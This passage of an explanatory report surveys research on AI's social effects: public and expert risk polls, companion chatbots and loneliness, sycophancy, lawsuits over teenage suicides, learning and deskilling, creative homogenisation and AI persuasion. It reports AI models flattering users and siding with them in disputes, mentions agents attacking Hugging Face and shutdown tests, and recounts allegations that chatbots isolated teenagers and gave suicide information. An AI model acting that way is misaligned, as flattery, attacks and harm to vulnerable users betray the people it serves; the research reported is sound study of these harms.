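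Quinnipiac's polls are the best test of whether the incidents changed public opinion, because Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after them. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, as Birnbaum reported in *55% of Americans say AI will do more harm than good*. By late September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay, the figure was 53%.

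The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. This is some evidence of a change, but chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap with samples of about this size. The August poll also came after news of the attack, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of September's warnings.

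The incidents therefore did not noticeably change Americans' overall view of AI, even though 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. However, all these questions were about AI's effects in general, so someone who already disliked AI because of jobs could have become much more afraid of rogue agents and still given the same answer.

Many people were worried about AI well before any agent broke into anything. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that in May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. The poll's wording differs from that of the 2026 questions, so comparing the results cannot show whether the fear has grown. But the 2023 result makes it harder to argue that the summer's headlines created the fear.

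### What researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the group's fourth and latest survey, which it carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

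AI researchers in the 2023 survey estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording quoted by Kestin and Soares. The mean estimate was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean had risen only about two points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10% is the next obvious one after 5%, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

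Researchers' answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of progress. In 2024, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. Since their answers to two related questions were 56 years apart, the researchers probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

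The low response rate is another reason for caution. If researchers who saw at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 34%, not 51%. But nobody knows whether they were, and the survey may also have missed worried people. AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. Grace argues in *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that critics underrate the survey because of misunderstandings.

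Some of those company researchers have given much higher estimates. Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers who questioned Palisade's shutdown tests, puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

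In September, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano avoided putting a number on the risk.

### What researchers worry about most

Researchers also worry more about other dangers than about a machine that pursues the wrong goal. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% said the use of AI to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% said the same of dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, authoritarian control and growing inequality, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

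The difference is much greater when researchers have to choose a single concern. Portfolio describes another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. The Argument found a similar pattern among voters. Many people in both groups take the possibility of catastrophe seriously when asked about it, but few name or rank it as their top concern.

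*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a wider group of 272 experts about 24 risks. They rated the risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

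These probabilities are for a far less extreme outcome than AI Impacts' estimates, though the numbers look similar. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) contrasts the results with an earlier forecasting tournament, which put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. IDM also reports that when the experts named their top three concerns, every risk appeared on fewer than 27% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first and the centralisation of power second.

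### Whether the public is more afraid

The public's fear of extinction is hard to compare with researchers', because pollsters mostly ask the public to choose between phrases such as "high risk", while researchers give percentages. If "high risk" means at least a 25% chance, the public is slightly more worried, since 33% of the public see a high risk and 26% of researchers give a, chance of 25% or more. Researchers are more worried if it means at least 10%, because 51% of them give a chance that high. AI Impacts also asked researchers about permanent disempowerment in the same question, which gave them another reason to choose a higher number. The most extreme view seems to be more common among the public, since 17% of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

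The two groups differ more clearly in their hopes. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Researchers can see a 10% chance of disaster and still be hopeful, because that leaves a 90% chance of something better. They also have more reason than most people to think well of AI, since they understand it better and make their living from it. In another study of forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases, so expecting faster progress does not explain the public's gloom.

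The public and AI researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In September 2026, 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing it down would be good, and 13% that it would be bad. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers preferred a faster global pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But they answered in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In October 2026, nearly 40% of researchers in a Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Only 103 people took part, too few to show that researchers had changed their minds.

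## Companionship and human relationships

In the British survey that predates ChatGPT, about half of respondents were concerned that people would come to prefer AI's company to each other's. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of that third had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A companion chatbot is one that people design or use as a friend, partner or confidant, so ChatGPT is one for some of its users.

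Chatbots have some advantages over friends. They answer at any hour, and HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* points out that they never tire or ask for anything in return. They adapt to the user's tone and interests and tend to agree. Their fluent replies can also make people feel understood even when they know they are talking to a program. Freire and colleagues discuss this as the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with far more understanding than it had.

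A chatbot may provide some company for someone with nobody to talk to, but it may lead someone with friends to spend less time with them or find them hard work by comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Living with AI Companions* that when people give their attention to a chatbot, those around them get less company and support.

### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), because earlier research had mostly interviewed existing users of such apps, who might have differed from other people. According to a summary of their results in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI assistant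 built for tasks. It did about as well as a conversation with a human stranger, largely because people felt heard.

Few people rely on strangers for company, so a stranger is a modest standard for comparison. In another study in the same review, people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may have forgotten earlier conversations. But a peer can become a friend, and a researcher quoted by 404 Media raises the concern that a few minutes of relief from a chatbot might remove the incentive to look for one.

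### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Some typed, some talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and some to one with a more engaging voice. Within each of these three conditions, some people discussed personal matters, some impersonal ones, and the rest chose their own topics.

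The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. They detected no significant effect of voice or topic on any of these, but people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people.

That second result does not come from a randomised comparison, because the researchers decided who got a chatbot with a voice but let participants choose how long to talk. If lonely people talk to a chatbot for half an hour a day and everyone else for five minutes, the heavy users will be lonelier on average even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Researchers can allow for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more because of the breakup. The trial also had no group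 that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one for four weeks is better or worse than not using one.

### Warmer chatbots and growing attachment

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of a Meta language model to make five versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and took a personal interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

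People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment grew over the month, with people reporting more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. People who had used those versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that the warmer versions produced one extra such case for every 23 people.

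Warmth had no discernible effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social ties. Both groups used a chatbot, so the result is little evidence about whether having one is good or bad for people, but it is evidence against the idea that a friendlier chatbot is a better remedy for loneliness. The most appealing version was moderately warm, and the typical commercial model of 2025 was already fairly close to it. Developers who test only first impressions would therefore have reason to make their models warmer still.

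A chatbot designed for wellness may do better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a six-week study in which college students who received such a companion app reported better emotional and general well-being than students who did not.

### Two weeks without AI

The most direct evidence on what existing users might be missing comes from having them stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They asked participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and blocked 36 AI websites in their browsers.

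Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small change, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to a point where about 46% of people were less lonely. The two-week group also saw more people in person and worked no less than the others, but their mood and well-being did not measurably improve. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

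Their comments suggest one reason. About 8% described turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. These conversations may ease loneliness even when that isn't why people start them. About 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. All of them had said they would give up AI for money, so the trial probably missed the people most attached to it. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed. Nearly one in five of those who finished the two weeks had used AI during that time, which may have made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

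Giving up AI had much the same effect however long people normally spent with it each day, whereas the heaviest users should have gained most if chatbots replaced time with people hour for hour. The effect was larger among those who had been using ChatGPT the longest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day.

### Following users for a year

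Surveys cover longer periods than these trials but are weaker evidence of cause. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities such as fictional characters and romantic partners, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, treated them more as companions or confided in them more also spent less time with people in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

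Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot show whether chatbots replaced human company or whether users already had little of it. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* covers a study that surveyed 2,149 people in four countries up to four times over a year. These participants also chose for themselves whether to talk to a chatbot.

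A chatbot could comfort someone on a bad evening and still, over months, leave that person with fewer people to call. No randomised trial described here lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect a relationship by giving advice about it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

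In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this partly with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the writers of these posts to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases. Reddit voters are not a moral authority, but a model that disagrees with them about half the time, always in the user's favour, is probably not weighing both sides.

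In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. Those who were flattered rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Yet they rated their chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

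People reported these intentions straight after a conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. The experiment also compared two chatbots with each other, so some of the difference may have arisen because the less flattering one persuaded people that they had been wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. A single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This suggests that the difference Cheng and colleagues found depends partly on what the flattering chatbot is compared with, although the two studies asked different questions.

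Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. People with the neutral chatbot felt noticeably better understood by humans than by AI, but this difference almost disappeared among people with the flattering one.

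So a chatbot might weaken a friendship without taking any time from it. Friends interrupt, misunderstand and sometimes say that the other person in a dispute had a point, and talking to them may seem less worthwhile to someone who can get sympathy on demand. However, the measured drop was small and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

Developers have an awkward incentive to build chatbots that flatter their users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the flattering chatbot, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

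### Deaths and lawsuits

Trials of ordinary users can easily miss rare but severe harm. If regular use of a chatbot seriously harmed one person in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have only about an 18% chance of including anyone affected. Researchers also monitor their participants and intervene if someone seems to be in danger. Most of what the public knows about the worst cases therefore comes from families and their lawyers.

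In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and cut him off from his family. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

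In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. For that ruling she had to assume the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parties told the court in January 2026 they had agreed to settle, which left that question without a verdict. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

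Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that Adam had misused the product, that he had been at risk long before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the dispute by then.

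Both sides may be partly right about the facts. A chatbot could recommend a helpline many times and encourage a boy in other messages to keep his thoughts between the two of them. A court would have to decide whether the company should have designed the chatbot differently, and whether that would have saved him.

### Rules on companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. A company must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring people to crisis services. When it knows a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

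China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It barred companies from designing services to replace human contact or encourage dependence. It also required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. Under the draft, minors needed a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship.

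Crisis procedures address the kind of harm alleged in the lawsuits. Time reminders address long sessions, which the trials covered less. Kirk and colleagues saw attachment grow in conversations of five to ten minutes a day, far too short to trigger either reminder. Telling people that a chatbot is not human may also change little, because the participants in these trials already knew that. California's law does not restrict flattery.

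## Learning, skill and original thought

Someone who uses AI for a task may do it better that day but be worse at it later without AI. This can happen because people build skill through practice. A student who works through twenty problems gets better at solving equations. If a chatbot supplies the answers, the homework may be excellent, but the student misses that practice. Because a test taken with AI is a poor measure of learning, researchers have to test people without AI and compare them with people who never had it.

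Handing over part of a task can also help. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing paragraph has more time for the harder parts of the assignment. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, therefore distinguish how long people study from how much they learn in that time. AI can affect both, and may reduce one while increasing the other.

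### A maths trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

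The researchers divided the classes into three groups, which differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had the textbook and their notes. Another used GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. It was also told to give hints rather than the answer.

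| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the AI groups are adjusted for students' earlier grades. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did about as well in the exam as students who had only a textbook. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both tools helped students learn.

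In the working-paper version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues consider two explanations for the plain chatbot's poor results. One is that it misled students, since it gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. If so, its users should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the practice problems it usually got wrong. But its logical errors, by far the most common kind, made no clear difference to their exam scores.

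The researchers favour the other explanation, that students used the chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" GPT Tutor did not give the answer, so students had to work out more of the steps themselves. That probably explains most of the difference between the tools, but GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, and the trial did not test the two changes separately.

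The students were poor judges of what they had learned. Users of the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse in the exam, and users of GPT Tutor thought they had done much better. The trial covered only one school. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the results do not show how much the students remembered later.

The common comparison between chatbots and calculators fits this trial badly. A calculator does the arithmetic correctly and leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas GPT Base would attempt whole problems and got about half of them wrong. Models have become much better at maths since 2023, which makes them safer to copy from, but a student who copies a correct answer still misses the practice of working it out.

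### The MIT essay study

A study of essay writing became better known than the maths trial, although its evidence is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp sensors to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports that people who used ChatGPT had the least connected activity across different parts of the brain, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna's team called the effect "cognitive debt" and reported that it lingered when people later wrote without help.

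People unsurprisingly remember less of an essay they did not fully write. The lingering effect would be more worrying, but the evidence for it comes from a final session with only 18 participants, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a published critique, *Comment on*, that the study's results "could be interpreted more conservatively".

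Weaker brain connections during a task are also not a sign of damage. A passenger's brain presumably does less navigating than a driver's, but that doesn't mean taking a taxi harms the brain. To show a lasting loss of ability, researchers would need to follow many more people for longer and measure both how well they write and what their brains do while writing.

### When AI tutoring works

Most trials have had better results than the one in Turkey. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomised trials, including that one, in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 58% of it.

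Some of the most encouraging results come from poorer countries. In Sierra Leone, a trial in 48 classrooms used a guided-learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of the weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. In Nigeria, secondary students who practised English with a chatbot in teacher-led after-school classes gained 0.24 standard deviations in English and 0.21 in their regular school exam, though part of the gain may have come from the extra classes.

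Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in the US. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group was allowed to use AI and the other was not. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards without AI. The group that had worked without AI answered 56.3% of questions correctly, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. About a fifth of this lead may have come from cheating, because the AI group broke the test rules more often. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, with no sign of cheating, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

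How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. Most users asked it to explain things, and they kept much of their advantage in the later test. Those who only had it write for them handed in essays that graders rated far above those of students without AI, but their advantage was gone when they wrote another essay alone a week later. Only about half a dozen students used it this way, though, and they may have cared less about the topic to begin with.

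Experiments that assign people a way of using AI provide stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same tool for help with their own work. In four, these learners did better in later tests. In one, undergraduates who followed a structured set of prompts gained 0.86 standard deviations over students who had only lecture slides, while those who used the AI as they liked gained almost nothing. Advice alone is less reliable. Written guidance on using AI to learn raised scores in one experiment, but in another it only led students to paste fewer questions into the AI.

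Good explanations may not be enough either. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), 400 adults practised setting up equations. When they made a mistake, some read an explanation written for that error, and others answered a chatbot's questions until they found the answer themselves. The second group later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar problems. Answering questions shows people what they still can't do, which they may overlook when an explanation makes them feel that the problem is solved.

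A well-designed AI tutor can match a human one, at least for exam preparation. *StudentBench* (2026) compared the two with 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, and found equivalent gains. One AI tutor did this for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. KQED reported that Harvard students learned more from an AI tutor in their rooms than in physics classes. The tutor's developer, Greg Kestin, had given it all the correct solutions, as Bastani and colleagues had done with GPT Tutor.

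In these trials, researchers set how much time students spend or give them a reason to try, but at home a student can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined ten years of records from an online maths platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they later did worse on such problems under supervision. Four of the researchers work for the platform's owner, which may gain or lose from AI. But the result fits a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite. Exam results suffered most among students who used AI and rushed through their homework, while AI users who spent as long on it as students without AI did just as well as them.

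AI may also make people less willing to struggle with a problem. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was taken away, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu suggests that people who get instant answers come to expect them.

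AI therefore seems to help when learners still have to find the answer themselves and spend the time they save on more study, but it tends to hurt when they can just ask for the answer and stop there. A more powerful model does not change this by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of earlier studies, found no reliable difference between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable ChatGPT-4. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), found that few studies test people on a different kind of problem or long afterwards, so nobody knows how long the gains last.

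### Doctors working without AI

AI may keep students from gaining a skill, and it could also cause experienced workers to lose one they already have. During a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and many trials have shown that doctors find more adenomas with this help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly have this help perform without it.

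The study covered four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. If the patients were similar in both periods, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000 afterwards, with a confidence interval of about 16 to 105.

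But the patients may not have been similar, because this was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Adenomas are much more common in older people, so a slightly younger group of patients would lower the detection rate even if the doctors were equally skilled. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything else that might have changed over those months, such as how busy the doctors were or why patients came. The study also had no centres without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway. The researchers stressed these limits themselves, according to Scimex.

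Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out, and a reminder might have corrected that. Another study, by Okumura and co-authors, suggests that using AI doesn't erode doctors' skill. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. The Polish result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't show that AI makes doctors worse.

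Losing a skill would also matter less if the software were always available and always right. Pilots have faced a similar problem for longer, and Bastani and colleagues note that the American aviation authority advised them to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. A hospital could similarly have doctors carry out some examinations without AI and check how many adenomas they find.

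### Better stories that are more alike

AI can improve each person's writing and still leave everyone with less variety to read. Suppose 100 people each write a story about a journey at sea. Without AI, some will have dull ideas and a few will have strange and excellent ones. If they all ask the same chatbot for a plot, 40 of them might write about a message in a bottle. Many of those stories may be better than what their writers would have thought of alone, but anyone who reads all 100 will get tired of the repeated plot.

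Doshi and Hauser found this pattern in a 2024 experiment in which only some writers could get plot ideas from a language model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that readers found the stories written with AI more creative, but that these stories were also more like one another. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the least creative writers gained the most, and writers tended to stay close to what the model had suggested. Writers could not have noticed the loss of variety by looking only at their own stories, and Pew's question to young adults about their own creativity could not have detected it either.

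Other researchers have found similar effects. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas produced a narrower range of them than people without AI. It also cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay. GPT-4 wrote those essays in full, so the result may overstate the effect of using AI only for suggestions. *One Tool, One Taste?* finds the same trade-off between individual creativity and variety in "vibe coding", in which people make software by telling an AI what they want.

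The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In the Middlebury trial, essays written with AI were no more alike than the others, even though some students had ChatGPT write for them. Contractor and Reyes suggest that this was because their essay questions allowed many good answers. A more important reason may be that they compared only essays by students who had answered the same question on the same topic and been given the same short text to read, so the essays were already very similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combined earlier experiments, also found that AI made ideas less varied only in some settings.

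Less variety is not always a loss. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better and their opening moves became more alike, perhaps partly because some of them stopped playing bad openings. *One Tool, One Taste?* also describes a contest for business ideas in which people working alone had more novel ideas, while those working with AI had more practical and valuable ones. A company that needs one workable plan might prefer the AI-assisted ideas. Variety matters more in fiction, or in research on a problem that nobody knows how to solve, where an odd idea may occasionally work.

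Much may depend on when people turn to AI. Most people open the same few chatbots and ask for ideas before they have any. Someone who writes a plot first and then asks for criticism has at least started from their own idea. Developers can also vary what the model offers, for example by having it take on a different character for each user. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies tried only a few combinations of tool, task and users, and tests which design choices keep a group's work varied.

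## Persuasion and shared facts

AI can affect public argument by changing individual minds in conversation and by weakening the evidence people use to agree on what happened. Suppose a town is arguing about whether its mayor took a bribe. A persuasive chatbot could talk some voters into supporting her anyway. If anyone can make a fake recording in a few minutes, voters may also be unable to settle whether she took the money.

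### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could out-argue skilled people in typed conversations about ten British policies. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes discussing it with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

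The human debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, the AI models raised people's ratings by 13 to 14 points compared with the control conversation, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Rise in ratings, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
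| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved so little that it could have been due to chance.

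AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over several years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

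A typed conversation between strangers suits a machine that writes this fast. Canvassers usually work in person, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them. The paper is also a preprint, released in June 2026 before a journal had accepted it. They later added a follow-up survey from September. Among people who responded again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

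### More facts, and more false ones

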